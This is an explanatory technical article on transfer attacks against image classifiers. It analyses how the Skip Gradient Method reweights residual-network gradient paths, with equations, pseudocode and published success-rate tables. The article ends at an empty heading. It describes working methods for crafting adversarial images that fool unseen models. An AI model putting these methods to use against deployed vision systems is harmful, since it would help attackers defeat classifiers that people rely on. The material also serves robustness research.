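# Skip connections, residual gradients and the transfer of adversarial examples

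## Background on transfer attacks and the paths inside a residual network

An adversarial example is an input, here an image, that someone has altered so that a trained classifier gets it wrong, though a person usually can't see the change. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found such alterations by searching for the small change that most increased a network's prediction error. They also found that the same change could fool a second network trained on a different subset of the data. This is called transfer. It matters for security because attackers can create adversarial examples using their own model, without access to the system they are attacking.

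Adversarial examples transfer better when they are made on some models than on others. Residual networks are very deep image classifiers with shortcuts, called skip connections, that carry a signal around groups of layers. In *Skip Connections Matter*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2020) found that adversarial examples made on such a network transfer much better if the attacker takes more of the gradient from the skip connections and less from the layers they bypass. This result depends on how attackers use gradients and on what makes up the gradient of a residual network.

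### Making an example on one model and trying it on another

In a transfer attack, the attacker uses the gradients of a surrogate model to create adversarial examples, then tries them on a separately trained target model without seeing its gradients or weights. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change allowed to any pixel value. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) limits most of its experiments to ε ≤ 16 on a scale of 0 to 255, because viewers perceive changes of that size as slight noise, if they notice them at all, and 16 is still the usual limit. The transfer success rate is the share of adversarial examples that the target model misclassifies.

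Write $f$ for the surrogate, $x$ for the clean image, $y$ for its correct label and $\ell$ for the loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. The attacker wants the $x'$ that makes $\ell(f(x'),y)$ as large as possible while no pixel moves by more than ε. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, solved this approximately in a single step, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

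$$x_{adv} = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \ell(f(x),y)\big).$$

The fast gradient sign method changes every pixel value by the full budget $\epsilon$, in whichever direction raises the loss. This would be the best possible perturbation if the loss were linear in $x$, and "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" argued that networks are close enough to linear for it to work. The output of a linear unit with $n$ inputs and weights of average magnitude $m$ shifts by $\epsilon m n$ under this perturbation, so the effect grows with the number of inputs even though no input changes by more than $\epsilon$. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 inputs.

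Kurakin and colleagues replaced the one large step with many small ones, and recomputed the gradient each time:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \ell(f(x^{t}),y)\big)\Big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi_\epsilon$ clips each pixel to within ε of its original value. They called this the basic iterative method (BIM); other papers call it I-FGSM. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) used a version called projected gradient descent (PGD) to train and test robust networks. PGD can start from a random point inside the budget and does not fix the step size. Later papers usually set BIM's step to ε divided by the number of steps, so that the total change cannot exceed ε. For transfer attacks, the three names mean nearly the same thing.

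In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) ran the basic attacks under the same conditions, using a ResNet-50 (a common residual network) as the surrogate, 1,000 photographs, ε = 16 and ten steps for the iterated attacks. The figures are percentages of images misclassified. VGG-16 and Inception-v3 are convolutional networks with other designs, and ViT is a vision transformer.

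| Attack | ResNet-50 itself | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2 | 54.6 | 32.8 | 11.9 |
| I-FGSM | 99.6 | 36.5 | 17.7 | 7.5 |
| I-FGSM with momentum (MI) | 99.9 | 57.9 | 37.4 | 14.5 |
| MI with random resizing (DI) | 98.7 | 71.0 | 57.1 | 27.5 |

Iterating raises the success rate on the surrogate from about half to nearly 100%, but lowers it on all the other models. FGSM even succeeds slightly more often on VGG-16 than on ResNet-50, the surrogate that supplied its gradient. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, had seen the same pattern with other surrogates and attributed it to overfitting: greedy steps climb to a poor local maximum of the surrogate's loss, which other models may not share. Their remedy, momentum (MI), adds a decaying sum of the earlier gradients to each new one, so that the steps favor directions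 that persist. Diverse inputs (DI), introduced by Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018) in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, randomly resizes and pads the image, with a set probability, before each gradient computation, so that the perturbation has to work on many versions of the image.

DI does not always help. In *The Scissors Effect*, Jiang and Chen (2026) found that it raised average transfer from 44.0% to 58.6% with an ordinary ResNet-50 as the surrogate, but lowered it from 76.0% to 65.7% when the surrogate was adversarially trained (trained on adversarial examples). Their tentative explanation is that random resizing displaces the gradient in both cases but averages out noise only where there is noise to remove. This would mean that an ordinary surrogate's gradient contains a useful direction and a lot of noise.

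MI and DI combine whole gradients, taken at different steps or on different versions of the image. In a residual network, an attacker can also separate a single gradient into parts, because it is a sum of terms, one for each path through the network.

### From blocks to paths

A residual network is a stack of blocks, each of which computes

$$z_{i+1} = z_i + f_{i+1}(z_i).$$

The input of the block is $z_i$. The residual module $f_{i+1}$ is a short run of learned layers, typically convolutions with normalisation and a simple nonlinearity between them. The skip connection is the bare $z_i$, which reaches the output unchanged. Substituting each block into the next gives, for three blocks,

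$$z_3 = z_0 + f_1(z_0) + f_2\big(z_0 + f_1(z_0)\big) + f_3\Big(z_0 + f_1(z_0) + f_2\big(z_0 + f_1(z_0)\big)\Big).$$

In a residual network with three blocks, the signal can go through or around the module at each block, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 routes, or paths, from input to output. The length of a path is the number of residual modules on it. One path has length 0, three have length 1, three have length 2 and one has length 3. A network of $n$ blocks has $2^n$ paths.

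The gradient splits along the same lines. Let $g = \partial \ell/\partial z_3$ be the gradient at the output of the last block, and $J_i$ the matrix of derivatives of module $f_i$ with respect to its input. The derivative of a whole block is then $I + J_i$, where the identity matrix $I$ comes from the skip connection, and the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_0} = g\,(I+J_3)(I+J_2)(I+J_1)$$

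$$= g + gJ_1 + gJ_2 + gJ_3 + gJ_2J_1 + gJ_3J_1 + gJ_3J_2 + gJ_3J_2J_1.$$

There are eight terms, one for each path. For instance, $gJ_3J_1$ is the gradient that comes back through the third module, takes the skip connection around the second, and passes through the first. Wu and colleagues' Skip Gradient Method in effect multiplies every $J$ by a decay factor. In real networks, some blocks change the size of the signal and so need a learned projection on the skip connection, and many ResNets apply a nonlinearity after the addition. The derivatives of those operations then replace the identity matrix, but there is still one term per path.

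This splitting is exact for the gradient but not for the network's output, because $f_3$ is nonlinear and acts on a mixture of everything before it, not on each part separately. *Do ResNets Route?* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the additive picture by switching the eight residual modules of a ResNet-18 on and off in all 256 combinations and averaging the outputs. The average gave the same class as the full network on 0.6% of images. The paper also used an exact decomposition in which each group of modules counts only for what its smaller subgroups do not already explain. The largest share of squared weight fell on groups of five modules in the ResNet-18 and groups of ten in the sixteen-module ResNet-34.

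Dherin and Munn (2025), in *On residual network depth*, reached a compatible picture algebraically. They expanded the output as a series that begins with the input, followed by a sum over single modules and then a sum over pairs. In the pair terms, the later module enters only through its derivative. They also point out that the paths share parameters and so are not independent members of an ensemble. Every $J_i$ in the sum takes its value from a forward pass through all the modules, so a short path's gradient is not the gradient of a standalone shallow network.

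### How much gradient each path carries

Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) introduced the path view and the measurements supporting it in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*. They trained their main network, which had 54 residual modules and 110 layers, in the standard way on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. For comparison, they trained a 15-layer VGG, a chain of layers without skip connections.

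They first removed one module at a time from the trained residual network, leaving its skip connection in place and doing no retraining. Error barely changed, except for a modest rise when the module was one of the few that reduce the image's resolution. Removing any single layer from the trained VGG reduced its accuracy to chance. The path view explains the difference, since deleting a module breaks half of the residual network's paths and leaves the other half intact, while deleting a layer from the VGG breaks its only path. A 200-layer residual network trained on ImageNet, the large standard collection of labelled photographs, gave similar results.

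Error rose gradually as more modules were removed. With ten gone, error on CIFAR-10 was around 20%, although only $2^{44}$ of the $2^{54}$ paths remained, about one in a thousand. (The paper gives one in a million, apparently by mistake.) With twenty gone, performance dropped severely. Shuffling the order of the blocks also raised the error smoothly. Veit and colleagues interpreted this as ensemble-like behaviour, in which no single path matters much. Given what Yan and colleagues found about interactions, the safer interpretation is that the network is highly redundant. Ghost networks, which are temporary variants of a trained model produced by random changes, depend on this tolerance.

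Deleting modules also removes a larger share of long paths than of short ones. Removing ten of the 54 modules leaves about a third of the paths that pass through 5 modules, but only about one in 2,800 of those that pass through 27. The network therefore keeps working after losing almost all of its long paths, which led Veit and colleagues to ask what the long paths contribute.

A network of $n$ modules has $\binom{n}{k}$ paths of length $k$. For 54 modules, path lengths average 27, and more than 95% of paths pass through 19 to 35 modules. *The Effective Depth Paradox* (2026) measures a network's depth by its average path length, which gives a two-layer residual block half the depth of a two-layer VGG block. This average counts all paths equally, although they carry very unequal amounts of gradient.

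Veit and colleagues measured how the size of the gradient depends on the length of the path it takes. They fed a batch of training images forward through the whole network, then chose $k$ modules at random for the backward pass. They sent the gradient only through the module at those $k$ blocks and only through the skip connection at all the others, which isolates a single term of the sum over paths. They recorded the size of the gradient at the input, repeating the measurement 1,000 times for each path length $k$. The size fell roughly exponentially as $k$ increased.

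They then multiplied the number of paths of each length by the typical gradient on a path of that length. Paths of 5 to 17 modules, or 10 to 34 layers in a 110-layer network, contributed almost all of the total gradient, although they make up only 0.45% of all paths.

A model with one parameter nearly reproduces this result. Suppose that each module multiplies the size of the gradient by the same factor $r$. Paths of length $k$ then contribute in proportion to $\binom{54}{k} r^k$, which is again a binomial distribution, now centred on $54r/(1+r)$. With $r = 1/4$, the centre is 10.8 modules, and paths of 5 to 17 modules contribute about 97% of the total. Long paths are far more numerous, but each extra module makes a path's gradient four times smaller, which outweighs their greater number.

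As a check, Veit and colleagues trained a network with only 23 randomly chosen modules active for each batch, so that path lengths in training centred on 11.5. Its error was 5.96%, against 6.10% for the full network, and the difference was not statistically significant. Training a network of this kind therefore doesn't require long paths, which is a stronger finding than long paths having small gradients.

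How the range changes with depth is less clear. In *Multi-Residual Networks*, Abdi and Nahavandi (2016) conjectured that it grows more slowly than the network does, and attributed this to exponential decay. But even with exponential decay, the centre of the distribution moves in proportion to $n$ if $r$ is fixed, so the conjecture requires $r$ to fall as networks deepen. Their evidence was classification error, and they did not measure gradients by path. The range of 5 to 17 modules cannot apply unchanged to a ResNet-18, which has only eight. The bias towards short paths should still apply, as long as modules shrink the gradient that passes through them.

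An attacker who runs ordinary backpropagation on a deep residual surrogate is thus already working mostly with short paths. Weakening the residual modules' share shifts the gradient further toward those paths, and it is not obvious that this should help. Veit and colleagues measured the size of each path's gradient, but adding up sizes ignores that contributions from different paths may point in opposite directions and cancel. Transfer depends on direction because, as Goodfellow and colleagues observed, a large enough perturbation needs only a positive dot product with the target model's gradient to fool it.

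The gradients of separately trained models rarely align. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) reports that the gradient directions of its models were almost orthogonal to one another for most images. Adversarial examples transfer much more often between models whose gradients do align. *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes an experiment with 16 pairs of small networks for reading handwritten digits. Half the pairs were trained to have parallel gradients and half to have perpendicular ones. The median transfer success rate was about 92% for the parallel pairs and about 17% for the perpendicular pairs.

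A surrogate's gradient at the input is a sum over paths through the network, and any small component it shares with a target's gradient is distributed among the terms of that sum. If the shared component is spread in proportion to the size of each term, reweighting the terms would not help the attacker. Reweighting could help if the gradient on some paths is more widely shared between models than the gradient on others.

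## How the Skip Gradient Method changes backpropagation

In the Skip Gradient Method (SGM), Wu and colleagues multiply the gradient by a single decay factor, γ, each time it passes back through a residual module and leave it unchanged on the skip connections. The gradient therefore shrinks more along paths that pass through more modules.

### The decayed gradient

Ordinary backpropagation through three blocks multiplies the gradient $g$ at the last block's output by $(I+J_3)(I+J_2)(I+J_1)$. SGM puts γ in front of each $J$:

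$$\tilde g = g\,(I+\gamma J_3)(I+\gamma J_2)(I+\gamma J_1)$$

$$= g + \gamma\,(gJ_1 + gJ_2 + gJ_3) + \gamma^2\,(gJ_2J_1 + gJ_3J_1 + gJ_3J_2) + \gamma^3\, gJ_3J_2J_1.$$

Each term comes from choosing either $I$ or $\gamma J$ in every bracket, so the term for a path through $k$ modules is its ordinary gradient term multiplied by $\gamma^k$. This scaling changes the sizes of the eight terms but not their directions.

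For a network of $L$ blocks, write $G_k$ for the sum of the ordinary gradients on all paths through exactly $k$ modules. Then

$$\tilde g = \sum_{k=0}^{L} \gamma^k G_k.$$

Setting γ = 1 gives the ordinary gradient. As γ approaches 0, only $G_0$ remains, the gradient along the path that takes every skip connection.

Real networks also have a few layers before the first block, often called the stem, and a classifier after the last one. Every path goes through these, so SGM does not decay them. With the stem's derivative $\partial z_0/\partial x$ included, the full update rule is

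$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\left(x^t + \alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}\left(\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_L}\,(I+\gamma J_L)\cdots(I+\gamma J_1)\,\frac{\partial z_0}{\partial x}\right)\right).$$

This is PGD with one change, and the attacker recomputes all the derivatives at each new $x^t$. Wu and colleagues took ten steps of size 2 with ε = 16 in most of their experiments. Ten such steps could move a pixel by 20, so the clipping $\Pi_\epsilon$ is needed to keep the change within 16. They used γ = 0.2 on ResNets and γ = 0.5 on DenseNets, with milder decay for single-step attacks (γ = 0.5 and 0.7, respectively). The extended version of the study, *On the Adversarial Transferability of Generalized "Skip Connections"* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2024), keeps the same update rule and uses γ = 0.6 in its main experiments as a compromise between architectures.

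The algebra differs slightly for DenseNets, because each module appends its output to its input instead of adding the two. The derivative of a layer is therefore the identity $I$ stacked on the module's Jacobian $J$, rather than $I + J$. SGM replaces $J$ with $\gamma J$ in this stack, so the gradient along a path through $k$ modules is still multiplied by $\gamma^k$.

### Implementation

A network with 16 blocks has 65,536 paths, but the attacker never has to list them. One step of the attack looks like this:

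```
# forward pass: the trained network, unchanged
z[0] = stem(x_t)
for i = 1 to L:
    z[i] = z[i-1] + f_i(z[i-1])
loss = cross_entropy(classifier(z[L]), y)

# backward pass
g = gradient of loss with respect to z[L]
for i = L down to 1:
    r = g · J_i(z[i-1])        # back through the residual module
    g = g + gamma · r          # ordinary backpropagation: g = g + r
G = g · (derivative of stem at x_t)

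# update, staying within eps of the original image
x_next = clip(x_t + alpha · sign(G))
```

SGM differs from an ordinary attack only by one multiplication per block, so it adds almost no computation. In a library that computes derivatives automatically, an attacker can get the same result by replacing the module's output $f(z)$ with $\gamma f(z) + (1-\gamma)c$, where $c$ is a copy of $f(z)$ that the library treats as a constant. This leaves the output's value unchanged but scales its derivative from $J$ to $\gamma J$.

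The published equation applies γ once per module. A module in a ResNet-50 contains three convolutions, so applying the decay at each one would multiply the module's gradient by $\gamma^3$. With γ = 0.6, that factor is 0.216, which is close to the value of γ that Wu and colleagues chose for ResNets. Values of γ are therefore comparable only between implementations that apply the decay in the same places. This matters for the extended study, where Wang, Mo and colleagues apply γ at every learned layer to adapt the method to networks without skip connections.

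### A worked example with sixteen blocks

ResNet-50 has 16 blocks. Suppose again that every module multiplies the size of the gradient by the same factor, or gain, $r$. SGM replaces $r$ with $\gamma r$, so a path through $k$ modules carries weight $(\gamma r)^k$ and the weights of all the paths add up to $(1+\gamma r)^{16}$. This gives

$$\text{mean path length} = \frac{16\,\gamma r}{1+\gamma r}, \qquad \text{share of the all-skip path} = \frac{1}{(1+\gamma r)^{16}}.$$

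Each path counts toward this mean in proportion to its weight. The table gives both quantities for $r = 1$, where modules pass the gradient back at full size, and for $r = 0.25$, which roughly reproduces the measurements by Veit and colleagues.

| γ | Mean length, r = 1 | All-skip share, r = 1 | Mean length, r = 0.25 | All-skip share, r = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no decay) | 8.0 | 0.0015% | 3.2 | 2.8% |
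| 0.6 | 6.0 | 0.054% | 2.1 | 10.7% |
| 0.5 | 5.3 | 0.15% | 1.8 | 15.2% |
| 0.2 | 2.7 | 5.4% | 0.8 | 45.8% |

In this simple model, using SGM is the same as attacking a network whose modules pass back less gradient to begin with.

At $r = 0.25$, paths through four or more modules carry 40% of the weight without decay, but 0.6% with γ = 0.2. With this decay, paths through at most one module carry more than four fifths of the weight.

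The effect of a given γ also depends on network depth. Wu and colleagues used γ = 0.2 for ResNets from ResNet-18 (8 blocks) to ResNet-152 (50 blocks). At $r = 0.25$, the mean path length would be 0.4 modules in ResNet-18 and 2.4 in ResNet-152, and the all-skip path's share would be 68% and 9%, respectively. If the best γ depended only on reaching an ideal path length, shallow networks would need less decay than deep ones.

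These figures are illustrations, not measurements of ResNet-50. The value $r = 0.25$ comes from training gradients on CIFAR-10, and an attacker's gradients on an ImageNet model could shrink at a different rate. A real module also has no single gain, because it amplifies some directions more than others and its derivative changes with the image.

The formulas also add the sizes of the path gradients as if they all pointed the same way. If the gradients were at right angles to one another, their squared sizes would add instead, and the average number of modules on a path, weighted by squared gradient size, would be $16(\gamma r)^2/(1+(\gamma r)^2)$. For $r = 1$, moving from γ = 1 to γ = 0.2 would cut this average from 8 modules to 0.6, rather than to 2.7. If a module's contribution points against the skip connection's, weakening it can even make the combined gradient larger.

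With γ = 0.2, the length of the three-module term $G_3$ shrinks by a factor of 25 relative to that of the one-module term $G_1$, whatever their directions. The formula doesn't determine how much each term contributes to the final gradient.

The all-skip path also contains operations that change the gradient. In a ResNet-50, it passes through the learned projections on four of the skip connections, which SGM does not scale down, and through the ReLU after each addition. The ReLU sets negative values to zero on the forward pass and blocks the gradient at the same positions on the backward pass. Which values are zeroed depends on the image and on all the earlier modules, so even the gradient along this path, which avoids every module, depends partly on what the modules computed.

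### Why relative weights matter and overall size does not

SGM makes most path gradients smaller, but a smaller overall gradient does not by itself change the attack, because the update uses only the sign of each pixel's gradient. Multiplying the whole gradient by a positive number leaves those signs unchanged.

If a pixel's gradient contributions are +1 from paths through one module and −1.5 from paths through four, they sum to −0.5, and an ordinary attack lowers the pixel by α. Multiplying both contributions by 0.5 gives −0.25 and the same step. SGM with γ = 0.5 multiplies the first by 0.5 and the second by 0.0625, which gives 0.5 − 0.094, or about +0.41, so it raises the pixel by α. With α = 2, the pixel is 4 higher on the 0 to 255 scale after this step than it would be under the ordinary attack.

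The same reasoning shows that decaying the modules is equivalent to amplifying the skip connections. Taking γ out of every bracket gives

$$(I+\gamma J_L)\cdots(I+\gamma J_1) = \gamma^L\left(\tfrac{1}{\gamma}I+J_L\right)\cdots\left(\tfrac{1}{\gamma}I+J_1\right).$$

The factor $\gamma^L$ multiplies every path equally, so taking the sign of the gradient removes it. Multiplying the gradient on each skip connection by 5 and leaving the residual modules unchanged would therefore give the same attack as SGM with γ = 0.2.

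An attacker could rescale the whole gradient between two blocks without any effect, because all paths pass through that point, but rescaling it inside a module would change the balance between paths.

Momentum does not alter this. The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues classes SGM as a model-related attack, and by default it builds attacks of that class on momentum (MI) instead of plain PGD. At each step, MI divides the new gradient $G$ by the sum of its absolute values before adding it to the running total:

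$$m^{t+1} = \mu\, m^t + \frac{G}{\lVert G\rVert_1}.$$

Any uniform factor in $G$ cancels in the division. Without the division, a step with a small gradient would count for less in the total, so SGM's shrinkage would itself affect the attack. The benchmark calls μ a decay factor too, but μ controls how quickly earlier steps lose influence, while γ acts within a single gradient.

### A direction that is not the surrogate's gradient

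SGM does not change the forward pass, so the surrogate computes its usual activations, prediction and loss, and the attacker evaluates every $J_i$ at those activations. The modified backward pass then generally produces a direction that is not the gradient of the surrogate's loss.

SGM changes only the backward pass, so its result is not the gradient of a network with weaker modules. If each block computed $z + \gamma f(z)$ in both directions, backpropagation would give the true gradient of that new network, but the network's activations, prediction and $J_i$ would all differ from the original's. The trained modules would also receive inputs unlike those they were trained on.

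In most cases there is no function at all whose gradient SGM computes. A network with one block and a linear module, $f(x) = Ax$, is enough to show it. Let the loss be half the squared length of the output, $\tfrac12\lVert x + Ax\rVert^2$. Written as a column, the SGM direction is

$$(I+\gamma A^{\top})(I+A)\,x.$$

For this to be the gradient of some function, the matrix in front of $x$ must be symmetric. Subtracting its transpose leaves $(1-\gamma)(A - A^{\top})$, which is zero only if $\gamma = 1$ or $A$ is itself symmetric. Otherwise, an attacker using SGM is not following the gradient of any fixed loss function, and a step is not guaranteed to raise the surrogate's loss.

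In practice, this weakens attacks on the surrogate very little, and Wu and colleagues' iterated attacks still succeeded on more than 99% of images. One reason may be that the true gradient is the best direction only for very small steps. In their single-step attacks on the surrogate, the true gradient did better when ε was below 2, and the SGM direction did better at larger budgets. The loss surface curves over these longer steps, so the slope at the starting point poorly predicts the loss at the end.

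Linear backpropagation (LinBP), from Guo, Li and Chen (2020), *Backpropagating Linearly Improves Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, also keeps the normal forward pass and changes only the backward pass, which it computes as if some of the network's ReLUs were absent. Guo and colleagues relate it to backward pass differentiable approximation, an earlier technique in which the attacker uses the real function in the forward pass and the derivative of a substitute function in the backward pass.

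LinBP makes a useful comparison because it changes what SGM preserves. For a module with two weight matrices and a ReLU between them, Guo and colleagues write the block's derivative as $1 + W_iM_iW_{i+1}$, where $M_i$ is a diagonal matrix of ones and zeros marking which values the ReLU let through. LinBP deletes $M_i$. In later layers $M_i$ can be mostly zeros, so deleting it lets much more gradient through the module and reduces the skip connection's share. Guo and colleagues considered this undesirable in light of Wu and colleagues' result, so they multiply the module's part by a number $\alpha_i$ that restores its original size:

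$$1 + \alpha_i W_iW_{i+1}, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{\lVert W_iM_iW_{i+1}\rVert_2}{\lVert W_iW_{i+1}\rVert_2}.$$

LinBP thus changes the direction of a module's contribution to the gradient but keeps its size, while SGM changes only the size. The two are easy to combine by multiplying $\alpha_i$ by a decay factor λ. With a ResNet-50 surrogate and a perturbation budget of 0.03 on a scale of 0 to 1 (about 8 out of 255), adding the decay with λ = 0.5 raised LinBP's average transfer success rate from 46% to 52%. Since $\alpha_i$ had already corrected LinBP's side effect on the size of the module's gradient, the gain must have come from reducing the modules' share below normal, which helped even after their direction had changed.

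### Whether SGM weakens lower layers more

Wu and colleagues argue that the reductions accumulate as the gradient passes backward through the network, so SGM reduces residual gradients more times at lower layers, which are nearer the image, than at higher ones. They connect this with the idea that skip connections already preserve low-level features well.

The three-block expansion bears out the first part, in a sense. The gradient that leaves the top module is $\gamma gJ_3$, with one factor of γ. The gradient that leaves the bottom module is

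$$\gamma\, gJ_1 + \gamma^2\,(gJ_2J_1 + gJ_3J_1) + \gamma^3\, gJ_3J_2J_1,$$

with one, two or three factors. In the sixteen-block example with $r = 0.25$ and γ = 0.5, the average is exactly one factor at the last module and 2.7 at the first.

At every block, high or low, SGM reduces the module's contribution relative to the skip connection's by a single factor of γ. The gradient reaching the bottom block may already include factors of γ from modules higher up, but these apply equally to the bottom module and the bottom skip connection. The one-module paths $gJ_1$ and $gJ_3$ both shrink by γ, so their ratio stays the same. In the sixteen-block example, paths through the first module carry 11% of the total weight with γ = 0.5, compared with 20% without decay. The figures for the last module are the same.

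SGM therefore gives more weight to gradient paths that pass through fewer modules, whether those modules are high or low in the network. Wu and colleagues believe that the attack works by drawing on low-level information. It may, but the accumulation of decay factors is not evidence for that. Any such tendency would have to come from differences in how the modules change the gradient. Wang, Mo and colleagues drop the remark from the extended study and say instead that the decay grows with the number of modules the gradient passes through, which agrees with $\gamma^k$. To weaken some layers more than others, an attacker would have to give each module its own decay factor, as some later methods do.

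## Experiments that remove or weaken residual gradients

Before weakening the gradients through all the residual modules at once, Wu and colleagues tried removing a few modules from the backward pass. In each of the last three blocks of a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, they sent the gradient through either the skip connection or the residual module. They used the resulting gradient to make adversarial examples from 5,000 validation images, using BIM with ε = 16, and tested them on a VGG19, which has no skip connections.

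When no part of the gradient was removed, the adversarial examples fooled VGG19 on 52.52% of images. The rate rose to 62.10% when the gradient skipped the last two modules, and was lowest when the gradient went through all three. In the extended study, Wang, Mo and colleagues say that success also falls if all of the gradient takes the skip connections, because it then contains very little information about the input.

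A ResNet-18 has 256 paths, and skipping two modules discards at least three quarters of them, so the attacker did better with a small part of the gradient than with all of it. But the last two modules make up the network's entire last stage, which works on the coarsest feature maps (7 by 7 positions), so this experiment can't show whether the gain came from shortening the paths or from dropping that particular stage. One of the two skip connections also contains a learned projection, which changed the gradient passing through it.

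### The same attack on eight surrogates

SGM weakens every module by the same factor. To test how much this helps, Wu and colleagues used five ResNets and three DenseNets as surrogates and Inception-v3 as the target. They chose 5,000 ImageNet validation images that all eight surrogates classified correctly, and attacked each with ten-step PGD, with and without SGM, at ε = 16 and γ = 0.5. They ran each attack five times with different random seeds. The table gives the number of residual modules in each surrogate and the average transfer success rates in percent.

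| Surrogate | Modules | PGD | PGD with SGM | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 8 | 23.23 | 28.92 | 5.69 |
| ResNet-34 | 16 | 24.38 | 43.43 | 19.05 |
| ResNet-50 | 16 | 22.80 | 36.71 | 13.91 |
| ResNet-101 | 33 | 22.98 | 38.38 | 15.40 |
| ResNet-152 | 50 | 26.56 | 44.84 | 18.28 |
| DenseNet-121 | 58 | 30.71 | 57.38 | 26.67 |
| DenseNet-169 | 82 | 30.90 | 60.45 | 29.55 |
| DenseNet-201 | 98 | 36.01 | 65.48 | 29.47 |

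The standard deviation over the five runs was below one point in every case, so chance variation in the attack can't explain the gains. Both attacks used the same trained networks, images and number of steps, and differed only in how the backward pass weights the residual modules. This is good evidence that the weighting causes the improvement.

The absolute rates depend on the set-up. The surrogates take images of 224 by 224 pixels and Inception-v3 takes 299 by 299, so Wu and colleagues had to resize each adversarial example before testing it on Inception-v3. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, found that resizing alone can significantly reduce transfer. Resizing would lower the rates of both attacks, though not necessarily by the same amount.

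Wu and colleagues used γ = 0.2 for ResNets in their main experiments. With this stronger decay, transfer from ResNet-152 to Inception-v3 rose from 44.84% to 57.22%, compared with 26.56% for ordinary PGD.

### Comparison with momentum and diverse inputs

PGD is a weak baseline for transfer, so it is more useful to compare SGM with methods designed for the purpose. Wu and colleagues compared it with momentum (MI) and diverse inputs (DI), using ResNet-152 and DenseNet-201 as surrogates. The targets were VGG19, Inception-v3, Inception-v4, Inception-ResNet-v2, SENet-154 (a deep residual network that also learns to reweight its channels) and whichever of the two surrogates had not made the examples. Averaged over these six targets, the success rates in percent are:

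| Attack | From ResNet-152 | From DenseNet-201 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 32.1 | 41.8 |
| MI | 54.9 | 63.4 |
| DI | 59.0 | 63.9 |
| SGM | 62.4 | 70.1 |
| MI + DI | not reported | 79.5 |
| MI + SGM | not reported | 79.8 |
| DI + SGM | not reported | 80.6 |
| MI + DI + SGM | not reported | 87.4 |

SGM beat both MI and DI on every target. Its lead over the better of the two ranged from 1.4 points (ResNet-152 to Inception-v4) to 8.5 points (DenseNet-201 to ResNet-152). The smaller leads are weak evidence that SGM is better, because Wu and colleagues tuned its γ in a sweep that included some of the same targets but ran MI and DI with the settings from those methods' original papers.

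Any two of SGM, MI and DI together reach about 80% transfer success, and all three reach 87%. Adding SGM to PGD, MI or DI eliminates 45 to 49% of the remaining failures, and adding it to MI and DI together eliminates 38%. If SGM only did what momentum or random resizing already does, it should add much less to them. Adding SGM to MI and DI lowers success on the surrogate, DenseNet-201, only slightly, from 99.76% to 99.42%.

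SGM also changes the image less than the momentum method (MI) does. Wu and colleagues report a root-mean-square change per pixel of 6.29 for PGD, 7.71 for SGM and 12.55 for MI, all with the same limit of 16. SGM transferred better than MI with a perturbation about 40% smaller by this measure.

For comparison with the PGD figure, ten steps of size 2 with independent random signs would give a root-mean-square change of $2\sqrt{10}$, or about 6.3. If the attack starts from the clean image, this suggests that the direction in which PGD moves a given pixel is nearly independent from one step to the next. With SGM, successive steps seem to move a pixel in the same direction slightly more often, even without momentum.

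Wu and colleagues also attacked three surrogates together (ResNet-34, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-201) and tested the resulting adversarial examples on the five remaining targets. PGD succeeded on 67.1% of images on average and DI on 87.9%. SGM alone did about as well as DI, so it no longer led as a standalone method. Combining SGM with DI raised the average success rate to 92.8%.

### Choosing the decay factor

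Wu and colleagues varied γ from 1.0 down to 0.1 and tested the resulting adversarial examples on VGG19, SENet-154 and Inception-v3. With ResNet surrogates, transfer improved as γ fell to 0.2. With DenseNets, it improved until about γ = 0.5 and then got worse. Wang, Mo and colleagues repeated the sweep with a ResNet-50 and again found that transfer peaked around 0.2.

In both studies, the best value of γ depended on the surrogate and hardly at all on the target, so an attacker can tune γ against any other available model. Wu and colleagues give the example of tuning γ for DenseNet-201 against VGG19, which gives 0.5, also the best value for attacking SENet-154. For the attack on three surrogates at once, they tuned γ for the two ResNets against DenseNet-201 and for DenseNet-201 against ResNet-152.

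The same γ suits both VGG19 and SENet-154, so the decay is probably removing a part of the gradient that is specific to the surrogate and of little use against any of the targets. If a shallow target shared mainly the surrogate's short-path directions and a deep target shared more of the long-path ones, the best γ should be lower for VGG19 than for SENet-154.

It is less clear why DenseNets need milder decay. Path length alone can't explain it, because DenseNet-201 has 98 modules and ResNet-152 has 50, so DenseNet-201 would need stronger decay. The reason may be that DenseNet modules start out with a smaller share of the gradient, because each adds only a few channels to the many it receives. Wu and colleagues did not measure these shares.

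Setting γ = 0 would fail on a standard ResNet because the gradient would be exactly zero on all but about a tenth of a 224 by 224 image. Three of the network's skip connections halve the resolution with a 1×1 convolution that uses only every second row and column. The gradient that follows the all-skip path back from the 7 by 7 output therefore reaches only 49 patches of the image, each at most 11 pixels wide.

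When γ is above zero, the pixels that get no gradient through the all-skip path get some from paths that pass through at least one module. That gradient may be very small, but the attack uses only its sign, so these pixels move by a full step too. Even with strong decay, therefore, most of the perturbation on a ResNet comes from short paths that include some modules.

### Success on the surrogate itself

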